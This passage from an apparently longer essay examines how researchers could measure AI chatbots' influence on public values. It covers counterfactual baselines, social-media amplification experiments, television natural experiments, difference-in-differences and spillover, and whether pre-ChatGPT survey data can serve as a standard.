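Each row is a correct answer to a different question. To work out which row comes closest to a society without chatbots, researchers need to know what chatbot users would have done instead, and the answer is probably a mixture. Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of the people who research politics with a chatbot would have searched the web, and the rest would have done no research. With the figures from Luettgau and colleagues, the chatbot's effect on these people's opinions would be 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.23, or about 0.07, which is over three times the effect measured against search alone. Some people probably would skip the research without a chatbot, because chatbots save effort. In the experiment, participants with chatbots finished their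 research in about 18 minutes on average, compared with almost 20 for those with a search engine.

How AI compares with an alternative also depends on which outcome is measured. *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer chatbot with a search engine on debated topics such as school uniforms. The 194 participants learned a similar number of new arguments and reasoned similarly well with either tool. But the paper also cites experiments by Melumad and Yun, with over 10,000 people, in which chatbot users gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web.

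Web search is also becoming a worse stand-in for a society without AI. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now show AI-written summaries. Someone who gave up chatbots today and went back to searching would still read text written by AI, unless they turned off or ignored the summaries.

### Amplified relative to what?

Social media researchers had a similar argument before ChatGPT existed. Critics accused platforms of "algorithmic amplification", meaning their ranking systems gave harmful or partisan posts more reach than they would otherwise have had. Draft laws in the United States and Europe used the term without defining it precisely. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) asked what a judge would have to compare a post's reach with, and found no clearly impartial baseline.

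The usual choice is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first from the accounts a person follows. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the old one, which gave researchers a ready-made comparison group. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used it to calculate an amplification ratio, which, after allowing for the different sizes of the groups, is:

amplification ratio = reach among users with the algorithmic feed / reach among users with the chronological feed

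A ratio of 1 means the algorithm makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles a post's reach. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), this experiment covered about 2 million users and found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. It found no evidence that the algorithm amplified content for users in extreme groups.

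This was a careful measurement, but a chronological feed has its own biases. Stray and colleagues note that it favours accounts that post often, offers no defence against spam, and can contain more posts that nearly break a platform's rules. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless.

Other baselines have similar problems. A random feed gives a spam post the same chance of appearing as a report on an election result, and random feeds also changed users' preferences in simulations by Carroll and colleagues. An older version of the algorithm reflects its designers' aims, and if both versions favour the same party, comparing them won't show the bias they share. One American bill nevertheless exempted feeds sorted chronologically, alphabetically, at random, by user ratings or by number of views, although these would show people very different things.

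A chronological feed also depends on which accounts people follow, and the platform has influenced that choice. Suppose years of account suggestions have led users to follow twice as many politicians from one party as they otherwise would. Their chronological feeds now contain twice as many of that party's posts. If their algorithmic feeds contain the same number, the amplification ratio is 1, and the platform appears to have had no effect.

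Even an audit that looks at both feeds from a single account can have this problem. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the two feeds on X (formerly Twitter) and notes that an account's activity in one feed may change what the platform shows it in the other.

Some researchers have compared more than two feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues with 2,000 Bluesky users around the 2024 US presidential election. Before the election, a feed designed to maximise engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed. After the election, it contained nearly 80% more. A third feed, which gave less weight to extreme users and people who post constantly, also showed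 less outrage than the engagement feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examines a feed that ranks posts by what Twitter users say they want to see. This ranking reduced angry and partisan posts but may have reinforced echo chambers.

The later article *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) accepts that no baseline is neutral and asks researchers to state exactly which one they are using. A measurement should specify the content, the alternative algorithm and the period, and it should compare several algorithms if possible. Claims about AI and public values could follow the same rule by naming the systems removed, their replacements and the dates. But the article also asks researchers to hold users' behaviour constant to isolate the algorithm's effect. That advice does not carry over to values, because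 the change in people is what researchers want to measure.

Stray and colleagues also warn that a comparison group is never fully isolated. If half of a platform's users get a new algorithm, they still interact with the other half, and publishers change what they post for everyone. These spillovers make a person without AI a poor model of a society without AI.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to model the whole society. They fitted a simulation to Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. Users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. An earlier experiment that gave individual Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed had found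 no change in their political attitudes, but it could not have detected a change in the structure of the debate. However, the simulation takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given. In a real society with chronological feeds, politicians and outlets would have written different posts to suit those feeds.

### Switching the algorithm on and switching it off

The counterfactual is a society that never had AI, but in most places researchers can only study what happens when people who already have AI stop using it. An experiment on X suggests that the two can be very different.

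Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. About 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

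The design amounts to two experiments. The first compared people who started with the chronological feed and switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. The second compared people who started with the algorithmic feed and switched it off with those who left it on. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For the four measures of political attitudes, a positive number means a shift in a conservative direction.

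| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

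The effects of switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant except the one on partisanship and hostility, while none of the effects of switching it off are. People who switched the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than people who stayed on the chronological feed. If switching it off undid the effect of switching it on, overall attitudes in the second experiment should have moved by about −0.12, but they hardly moved.

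Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people saw and whom they followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and it cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11%. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so their new feed still drew on accounts that the algorithm had helped them find.

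The researchers assigned feeds at random, so they have good evidence that switching the algorithm on changed attitudes. Their explanation of why switching it on and switching it off had different effects is plausible but less certain. Participants had chosen their original feeds, so the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference, but an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, might explain both why some people avoided the algorithm and why they reacted to it more strongly. The switch-on experiment was also much smaller, with about 1,200 people compared with almost 3,800. Its effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and were measured on one platform during one summer.

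### Why removing AI would not bring that society back

For public values, a persistent effect is:

persistent effect = values after AI is removed − values if AI had never been there

Suppose that a country where 55% support the four-day week bans all chatbots, nothing else relevant happens, and a year later support is 54%. If 48% would have supported the policy in a society that never had AI, then chatbots had accounted for 7 points of support, and 6 of them outlasted the ban. The one-point drop after the ban therefore understates how much chatbots had influenced support.

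Part of an effect can persist because people keep their new opinions, as some participants did a month after a single conversation with a chatbot. The X experiment suggests that an effect can also persist through people's surroundings. A person who stops using AI keeps the accounts, newsletters and perhaps friends they found through it, which continue to influence them. Across a society, laws passed and politicians elected with the help of AI-influenced opinions would also stay in place. A ban on AI would itself be a major political event, and the arguments about it could change what people think of technology, work and the state.

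A trial in which people give up AI for a few weeks measures only the part of AI's influence that depends on its continued presence. That part can be far smaller than a system's total effect since its release, so the trial cannot show that AI has had little influence on them. The result is still useful to a government deciding whether to restrict a system now.

### Why would that society's values matter?

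Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and established that 48% of people would support the four-day week in a society without AI, it would still be unclear why anyone should defer to that figure.

A society without AI would still have manipulation through propaganda, advertising and newspapers whose owners have political aims. It would also still have campaign videos like the one Chen and colleagues used, which raised support for lower tuition fees by 13.5 points in a minute or less. People in that society would lack whatever people have learned from AI. Participants in the study by Luettgau and colleagues believed more true statements and fewer false ones after researching a topic with a chatbot. Many could have learned the same things from a search engine, but those who would not have searched would have stayed misinformed, and opinions based on their mistakes would not carry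 more authority just because AI played no part in forming them.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes this objection further. It rejects the picture of AI imposing alien values on a coherent culture, and argues that in countries with bad institutions, some of the population's values help keep those institutions in place, and an AI system built to follow people's current preferences strengthens them. This implies that the values people would have held without AI may be the ones that keep them badly governed. That is a good reason not to treat inherited values as sacred, but it leaves open who should decide which values to change, and an AI company is not an obvious choice.

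Defenders of the counterfactual can reply that a baseline may measure influence without being an ideal. In a drug trial, doctors compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo. The comparison shows what the drug did, though nobody thinks patients should aim to be like the placebo group. Comparison with a society without AI can likewise show that AI raised support for the four-day week by 7 points, even if that society is ignorant and full of propaganda.

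This reply works for measurement, but anyone who gives it can no longer claim that the society without AI should guide decisions. A developer that wanted its chatbot to follow the 48% would still have to explain to the 55% why a hypothetical public's opinions should count for more than theirs.

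## Can data show what people would have valued without AI?

Researchers can estimate some of AI's effects on people's values, but probably not the values a whole society would hold without it. The most useful methods come from research on television. A channel often reached one town years before another, so economists could compare places that had it with places that did not. There were far fewer such delays with chatbots, which makes these comparisons harder.

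### How an uneven rollout stands in for an experiment

In an ideal experiment, researchers would give a new medium to a random half of a country's towns and withhold it from the rest. Television did not spread that way, but cable companies and licensing officials sometimes decided which towns got a channel for reasons that had little to do with local opinion. In those cases, comparing towns can be almost as informative as an experiment.

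The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure an outcome in both groups of places before and after the medium arrives, and subtract one change from the other:

effect = (after − before, in places that got the medium) − (after − before, in places that did not)

Suppose support for a policy rises from 40% to 50% in towns with a new channel, and from 34% to 40% in towns without it. The estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 points. The six-point gap at the start doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares changes in support, not levels. A recession that raised support equally everywhere wouldn't affect it either.

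The method rests on an assumption called parallel trends. If Y₀ is the outcome that a place would have without the medium, the assumption is:

average change in Y₀, in places that got the medium = average change in Y₀, in places that did not

Researchers can't directly check whether both groups would have changed in the same way without the medium, because one group had it. They can check whether the groups changed in the same way in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. They also have to assume that the medium had no effect on the places that lacked it. For AI, this second assumption is at least as problematic as the first.

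### Four studies of television

Fox News, a conservative American news channel, launched in October 1996. Cable systems had room for only so many channels and cable companies signed with Fox at different times, so by November 2000 about a fifth of towns with cable had it, and neighbouring towns often differed. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared the Republican share of the presidential vote in 9,256 towns across 28 states. These are the simple averages:

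| | 1996 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with Fox News by 2000 | 47.9% | 53.8% | +5.9 points |
| Towns without it | 46.7% | 53.8% | +7.1 points |

If we put these figures straight into the formula, Republicans appear to have lost 1.2 points because of Fox News. But the figures give a village the same weight as a city, and the towns with Fox News were larger and more urban than those without it, with cable systems that carried far more channels. When DellaVigna and Kaplan weighted towns by the number of voters and compared similar towns in the same congressional district or county, they found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 points where Fox News was available. They estimate this gain at about 200,000 votes nationwide.

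DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate changes sign with the choice of comparison towns, so it needs extra support. In its support, they show that towns that later got Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996. But an earlier draft of their paper found no effect, so results of this kind can depend heavily on how researchers build the comparison.

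The study measured votes, and an election result can change without anyone's values changing. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox News did not cover directly, and DellaVigna and Kaplan take this as a sign of a general ideological shift. But turnout rose as well, so part of the gain probably came from conservatives who started voting.

Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) found much larger effects in Russia. They studied the 1999 parliamentary election, again with votes as the main outcome. Only one national television channel was independent of the government at the time, and its signal reached about three quarters of the population. The researchers compared areas with better and worse access to it. Access cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by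 6.3. Viewers had few other national sources of criticism of the government, which may be why the effect was so much larger than that of Fox News.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied how the spread of the Globo television network affected births in Brazil. Most of the country watched Globo's evening soap operas, in which families were very small by Brazilian standards. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under in 115 of these series, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Governments tended to grant broadcasting licences as political favours, so Globo's arrival in an area had little to do with how fast the birth rate there was already falling.

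In a June 2008 version of their paper, La Ferrara and colleagues used census data from 1970 to 1991 for 3,659 areas. Where Globo was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points lower, which is 6% of the average and about the drop they would expect from two more years of schooling. The effect was larger among poorer and less educated women. It was absent among women under 25 and strongest among those aged 35 to 44, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

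The checks in this study are unusually good. In an October 2008 version, La Ferrara and colleagues report that fertility fell only after Globo arrived, and that Globo's presence in neighbouring areas did not predict local births. Parents in areas with Globo more often named children after current soap opera characters. A rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births, so the content of the programmes probably mattered, not just access to television. But the census did not record views on family size. The women may have come to want fewer children, or may have wanted fewer all along and learned from television that small families were respectable.

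Only the study of rural India included questions about people's values. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) used surveys conducted between 2001 and 2003 in 180 villages, 21 of which got cable television during that time. After cable arrived, women were less tolerant of wife-beating, expressed less preference for sons and reported more autonomy. Jensen and Oster described some of the effects as similar in size to those of five extra years of education. They also found changes in behaviour, with school enrolment rising and fertility falling.

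Iversen and Palmer-Jones reanalysed the data in *All You Need is Cable TV?* and reproduced most of the results. However, they found no effect on women without education, and the effect on tolerance of violence shrank when they built the index of attitudes differently. They also doubt that the sample was large enough, a fair worry with only 21 newly connected villages. Another problem with any survey of this kind is that a woman who gives a different answer after watching urban families on television for a year may have changed her mind about violence, or may have learned which answer a visiting interviewer expects.

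The two best-documented studies, of Fox News and Globo, provide the least direct evidence about values, and the one that measured values has the least reliable numbers. Researchers studying how AI changed what people value should expect the same trade-off, because official records cover votes and births but not people's values.

### Why chatbots are harder to study than television

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a single day to anyone with an internet connection in most of the world, whereas some American towns waited four years for their cable company to make room for a new channel. China is among the countries that never got access, but it has its own chatbots and a very different political system, so data from there is little help in estimating what Americans or Italians would think without AI.

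When no towns got chatbots later than others, researchers usually compare users with non-users. But people who choose to use chatbots are younger on average and differ in other ways that affect how their opinions develop. Suppose young people would have come to support the four-day week faster than older people even without chatbots. A difference-in-differences comparison of users with non-users would then wrongly attribute this generational difference to chatbots. Adjusting for age removes that error, but researchers can't adjust for traits that no survey recorded.

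Chatbots are also hard to study because they keep changing. Fox News in 2000 had a recognisable slant, which researchers could measure from its broadcasts. A chatbot's answers depend on the model, hidden instructions from the company, filters around the model and, increasingly, what the system has stored about the user. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies do not consistently disclose changes to the hidden instructions. People who used ChatGPT in 2024 therefore received many different treatments, and if some pushed users left and others right, a study that groups them together could find no effect.

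Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask chatbots the same questions every day or week and save the answers. Their own project, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of socially contested topics. Early results suggest that in August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing more requests about Israel. A month later, as legislators in Texas debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more requests about abortion, but its refusals returned to their usual level within a week. Metaxa and Engler caution that these figures do not establish why the refusals changed.

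Such a record would help with causal questions as well as transparency. If one company's chatbot suddenly changes how it answers questions about abortion and its competitors' chatbots do not, the change would resemble the uneven spread of Fox News, and researchers could compare the opinions of the two groups of users before and after it. They would need regular surveys that ask which chatbot people use, and the change would have to last much longer than a week to shift many opinions. Like the experiment by Velez and colleagues, this comparison would measure only the difference between two versions of AI.

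### When non-users change too

Spillover is the influence a technology has on people who do not use it, through people who do. A non-user may hear a chatbot's argument from a friend, read it in an article that a journalist drafted with AI, or live under a law that chatbot users voted for.

In an invented example, half of all adults would support some policy if AI did not exist, and the share is the same among those who later use chatbots and those who don't.

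| | Support without AI | Support with AI | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| Non-users | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| Gap between them | 0 points | 2 points | |

Researchers can observe only the column with AI. They see a 2-point gap between users and non-users and conclude that AI moved users by 2 points, when it moved them by 6. Parallel trends hold in this example, because users and non-users would have been identical without AI. The error comes from treating non-users as unaffected by AI.

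The error is worse for society as a whole. If 40% of adults are users, AI raised total support by 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 points. The same total can be split another way:

effect on society = effect on non-users + (share of users × gap between users and non-users)

With these numbers, that is 4 + (0.4 × 2) = 4.8. The comparison detects only the 0.8 points and misses the 4 points that reached everybody. A larger sample would make the estimate of the 0.8 more precise but would still give no information about the 4.

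Spillover can also make AI look more influential than it is. Suppose 40% of people use AI and it moves them 6 points towards a policy, while non-users, annoyed by what they see as machine-made opinion, move 2 points against it. The gap between the two groups is then 8 points, but support across society has risen by only −2 + (0.4 × 8) = 1.2 points.

Researchers can sometimes measure local spillovers, for example by offering free chatbot subscriptions to many people in some randomly chosen towns and to few in others, then comparing non-users in the two groups of towns. La Ferrara and colleagues made a related check when they looked for effects of Globo in neighbouring areas. But a comparison between towns cannot detect influence that travels through national newspapers, parties or laws, because that influence reaches all the towns alike. The television studies share this limit. If Fox News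 had changed what Republican candidates said across the country, towns without the channel would have heard the new message too, and the comparison would have missed that effect.

### Political comments after ChatGPT's release

Because no group of people untouched by AI is available, some researchers use an earlier period instead. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, using almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum. The main group of comments dates from September 2022 to the end of February 2023, three months either side of ChatGPT's release. The comparison group dates from the same months a year earlier, so that seasonal changes would cancel out.

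The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as a Democratic phrase and "gas prices" as a Republican one. They labelled commenters liberal or conservative based on the average score of their comments between June and the start of December 2021.

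Liberal authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal after ChatGPT's release, and conservative authors' comments became 0.0026 more conservative, according to the difference-in-differences formula. Wang and colleagues equate the shift with moving a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The numbers are small because most comments score close to zero.

The picture changes when the two years are separated, which their published coefficients make possible:

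| Change in score after 30 November | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022–23, when ChatGPT came out | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Difference | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |

The comments hardly shifted in the winter of ChatGPT's release. Almost all of the effect comes from the year before, when both groups drifted towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier seasonal pattern, not an absolute divergence. Their conclusion therefore assumes that both groups would have drifted towards the centre again without ChatGPT.

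There is good reason to doubt this, because Wang and colleagues labelled commenters partly by their comments from September to November 2021, which are also the "before" comments of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use a few Republican phrases that autumn would be labelled "conservative", but their later comments would usually look less conservative. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce a drift to the centre in the winter of 2021 but not a year later, when all the comments came from outside the labelling period. Comparing the two years could then show polarisation even if ChatGPT had no effect.

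Regression to the mean should also be strongest among people who comment rarely, since a label based on a handful of comments is less reliable. The estimates follow this pattern, at −0.0082 and +0.0072 for less active authors and −0.0022 and +0.0019 for active ones. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to less active authors relying more on ChatGPT. They cite longer comments and lower scores from a program that estimates how likely a text is to be human. But these results, like the estimates, are differences from the previous year. In the winter of ChatGPT's release, less active authors' comments stayed about the same length, and their scores rose slightly.

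Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates and found no similar polarisation, which makes the midterm elections of November 2022 a less likely cause. But changing the date doesn't fix the problem with the labels. A simple test would be to label authors from comments made well before both years and check whether the effect remains.

Their finding about tone does not have this weakness. Hostility in comments fell by about 0.004 in the winter of 2022, on a scale where the average is 0.504, but did not fall in the winter of 2021. It also fell in comments that the program classed as human-written. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite, AI-assisted comments made other people more polite. This would be spillover, and it would mean that Reddit users who avoided ChatGPT were no longer a comparison group unaffected by AI.

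The evidence for it is weak, however. The program gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, even though a large share of the comments predate ChatGPT, so it does not reliably identify human writing. The end of an election campaign might also have calmed people down.

Even a flawless version of this study would not show a change in values because, as Wang and colleagues state, they measured what people posted and not what they believed. They also report that AI-assisted replies tend to agree with the posts they answer. If so, a forum could fill up with more partisan text without any change in its members' convictions.

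### Bans, outages and random access

Sometimes an AI service becomes unavailable in one place for a while. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers who share their work on GitHub and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools to get round the block increased, and so did their use.

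For searches and tools, Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that matches the affected one before the event:

synthetic Italy = w₁ × country 1 + w₂ × country 2 + …

The weights add up to 1, and researchers choose them so that the mixture follows Italy closely up to the ban. Any gap after that is the estimated effect of the ban. With monthly opinion surveys, researchers could have estimated the ban's effect on Italians' values in the same way. But the mixture would have consisted of countries that still had ChatGPT, so the gap would show how four weeks without it affected Italians' values. To estimate what a society would value if it had never had AI, researchers would need a mixture of countries without AI.

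Four weeks is also a short time for values to change. Relatively few people used ChatGPT in early 2023, and many who did could evade the block. Even without these problems, a null result would have meant little, because effects can outlast their cause. This seems to have happened when X users switched off the platform's algorithm.

Outages are even shorter. Researchers have used ChatGPT outages to study stock trading, where a few hours can matter, but few people would change their views on privacy or equality because of such a short outage.

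Giving people access to AI at random solves the problem of self-selection, and several well-known experiments have used this method to study work. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to a randomly chosen subset of a group of professionals and measured the speed and quality of their writing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond instead studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to its customer service staff in stages, and measured how many problems the staff solved per hour.

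The same designs could measure values if researchers added the right questions and repeated them for a year or two. Most political experiments with chatbots cover a single conversation or research session. A long trial would be expensive, and many people in the group without free access would use chatbots anyway. It would also start years too late to measure the effect AI has had since 2022.

### Asking a model trained on older text

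A more speculative idea is to put survey questions to a language model trained only on text written before a certain date. In 2024, Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed that psychologists use models trained on historical texts to simulate how people of past periods would have answered their questions. A model trained only on text from before December 2022 might similarly simulate how the public of that time would have answered.

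If nobody asked people in 2021 whether an AI system should be allowed to refuse its owner's orders, a model might fill the gap with a rough estimate of what they would have said. Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee trained a language model on data from the General Social Survey, which has questioned Americans since 1972, to estimate answers for years in which the survey left a question out. The model did clearly better on questions asked in other years than on questions the survey had never asked.

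Estimating what people would think today without AI is much harder, and no one seems to have published a convincing attempt. A model trained on text that ends in 2022 has no information about later wars, prices or elections, so it can only describe what people thought up to then. Researchers could supply it with news from the years since, but that would bring AI's influence back into the estimate, because people wrote that news in a society that already had chatbots, some of them with a chatbot's help.

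There are two other sources of error. First, developers normally teach a model to answer questions using examples and ratings from people today, which may introduce today's values. Second, people who write a lot don't represent the public as a whole. Metaxa and Engler cite a 2023 comparison of language models with an American opinion poll, in which the models' answers differed considerably from the public's and matched those of older and widowed people especially badly.

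Researchers can test the method on years before chatbots. They could train a model on text up to 2012, give it the news of the next four years, and compare its answers with surveys from 2016. If its answers were off by 5 points on average, the method would be no use for detecting an AI effect of 3 points. A good result would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a model might predict four ordinary years well and still fail for the years after 2022.

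### What the evidence can bound

Data can sometimes give a range when they cannot give a single answer. Suppose that over four years, places with early access to an AI system moved 4 points further than places that got it later. Parallel trends may not hold exactly. But if the gap between the two groups never changed by more than half a point a year before the system arrived, researchers might assume that it would not have changed faster afterwards without the system. That allows for an error of 2 points either way over the four years, so the effect would lie between 2 and 6 points. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth have developed a formal version of this reasoning. The range is reliable only if the assumption about the gap holds, but readers can see that assumption and dispute it.

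Spillover is harder to bound. In the invented comparison of users and non-users, the gap was 2 points. If AI pushed non-users in the same direction as users, or not at all, it must have moved users by at least 2 points. But the gap sets no upper limit, because users might have moved 3 points and non-users 1, or users 20 and non-users 18.

An upper limit has to come from other information. Suppose non-users' support has risen by 5 points since 2022, and economists think that everything apart from AI, including prices and elections, changed it by between −1 and +3 points. Then AI raised support by between 2 and 6 points among non-users, and by between 2.8 and 6.8 points across society as a whole, where 40% of people are users. That range would rule out claims that AI had no effect or an effect of 15 points. But almost all of its width comes from the economists' guess about what would have happened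 without AI, and better data on chatbots would not narrow it.

Experiments and rollouts can show fairly well how a particular chatbot affects its users compared with a specific alternative, but they cannot identify an influence that reached everyone at about the same time, because no unaffected group is left for comparison. Only survey answers collected before the influence began are certain to be free of it.

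## Can public values from before ChatGPT be kept as the standard?

A snapshot baseline is a record of public values at a fixed past date, usually just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is useful for noticing change but is a poor standard for AI systems to follow.

In the weaker version of this proposal, researchers compare each new survey with the record and treat any departure as suspect until someone explains it. In the stronger version, developers use the record as the alignment target, so a chatbot released in 2030 would still follow the values of 2022. The stronger version applies Carroll and colleagues' frozen initial reward objective to a whole public.

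Both versions have practical advantages over using a hypothetical society without AI as the baseline. The interviews took place, so nobody has to guess what people would have said. Later chatbots can't change what someone told an interviewer in 2018. Much of the data is free to download, so a journalist who doubts a company's account of public opinion can check it.

### The surveys behind a snapshot

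The broadest record is the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covers 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the European Values Study, the survey's sister project. People said how important religion, work and politics are in their lives, which qualities children should learn, whether abortion and the death penalty can be justified, and whether freedom matters more than security. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) reports that fieldwork started in January 2017 and stopped for a year during the pandemic. About 84% of the interviews completed by the end of 2021 were face to face.

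Wave 7 of the World Values Survey is officially dated 2017 to 2022, but its dataset runs past ChatGPT's release. The final update added India, where interviews took place in 2023, as the European Values Study notes. In *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0*, Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues give 2 July 2023 as the end of data collection. The American interviews date from 2017 or 2018. A global snapshot from before ChatGPT therefore has to leave out India, the world's most populous country, or use its answers from the previous wave, which ended in 2014.

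The General Social Survey has a much longer American series. Its 2021 round ran from December 2020 to May 2021 and reached 4,032 people. According to NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2024), the pandemic forced the survey to move from home interviews to the web. The response rate was 17.4%, down from well over 50% in earlier decades, and people could no longer choose "don't know" on opinion questions.

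These changes make it hard to tell whether a shift in survey results comes from new values or new methods. Religion News Service reports that fewer Americans said in 2021 than in 2016 that they prayed often, took the Bible literally or had a strong religious affiliation, although these measures had previously held steady. The pandemic may have weakened people's faith, or religious people may have been less likely to fill in a web form. In earlier years, some people may also have told interviewers that they prayed more than they did.

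In 2022 the survey combined home, web and phone interviews. NORC's *What's New in 2022* warns that changes in either year may be due to the method, and that neither the web nor the home interview is the correct one. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* partly fixes this by weighting the web group and the group who spoke to an interviewer separately, so that each matches the population and researchers can compare like with like. So even when the answers are fixed, the percentages depend on how researchers weight them.

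The tenth round of the European Social Survey finished in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, but it lacks Human Values Scale data for nine countries, including Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden. The scale is the survey's main measure of basic values such as security, tradition and independence. These countries replaced interviews with web and paper forms, and European Social Survey's *Face-to-face and self-completion modes* (2023) explains that the forms left out the scale to save space. The survey's latest data from the scale for Germany before ChatGPT are therefore from the 2018 round.

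The same document cautions that the pandemic may have changed attitudes, so the date of each country's fieldwork matters. The final years before ChatGPT are an odd baseline because many respondents were answering questions about trust, freedom and government during the pandemic.

Changes to the European Social Survey will also complicate later comparisons. Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026), in *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, describe the survey's plan to stop using interviews entirely. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* reports that the scale has changed from 21 items to 20 shorter ones. If Europeans appear to value tradition less in 2028 than in 2018, part of the difference may come from the new questionnaire.

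### One question, several standards

Even a survey with stable wording can give very different standards depending on the year. Since 1965, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether immigration should be increased, decreased or kept at its present level. These are some of the results in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026):

| Poll | Increased | Present level | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
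| May–June 2020 | 34% | 36% | 28% |
| June–July 2021 | 33% | 35% | 31% |
| July 2022 | 27% | 31% | 38% |
| June 2024 | 16% | 25% | 55% |
| June 2025 | 26% | 38% | 30% |
| June 2026 | 31% | 35% | 29% |

The first three polls all predate ChatGPT. A developer who picked 2020 as the baseline would build a chatbot for a public that leaned slightly towards more immigration, while one who picked 2022 would build it for a public that clearly leaned towards less. The choice also affects how much opinion seems to have changed. The share who want less immigration is 1 point higher today than in 2020, but 9 points lower than in July 2022. Neither comparison shows that it reached 55% between July 2022 and today.

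Averaging several polls makes the standard less dependent on a single summer. Across the five summer polls from 2018 to 2022, an average of 32% wanted less immigration and 30% wanted more. Over the ten summers from 2013 to 2022, the averages are 34% and 26%. So someone still has to choose the number of years, and that choice determines whether the standard shows a public that was almost evenly split or one that leaned towards less immigration.

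How long a snapshot of public values stays accurate also depends on the question. Gallup also asks whether immigration is a good or bad thing for the country, and the share answering "good" fell 13 points, from 77% in 2020 to 64% in 2024. That is about half the 27-point rise in the share who wanted less immigration. People's general attitudes seem to have been steadier than their views on policy, perhaps because they answer the policy question by comparing what they want with a level of immigration that keeps changing. A snapshot of general attitudes would probably stay accurate longer, but it would give a chatbot less guidance on any particular dispute.

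### Recommenders had already influenced opinion

Critics of the snapshot can point out that AI was in use before popular chatbots arrived in November 2022. Recommender systems were already widespread throughout the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, so its results include any changes those systems had made to people's values.

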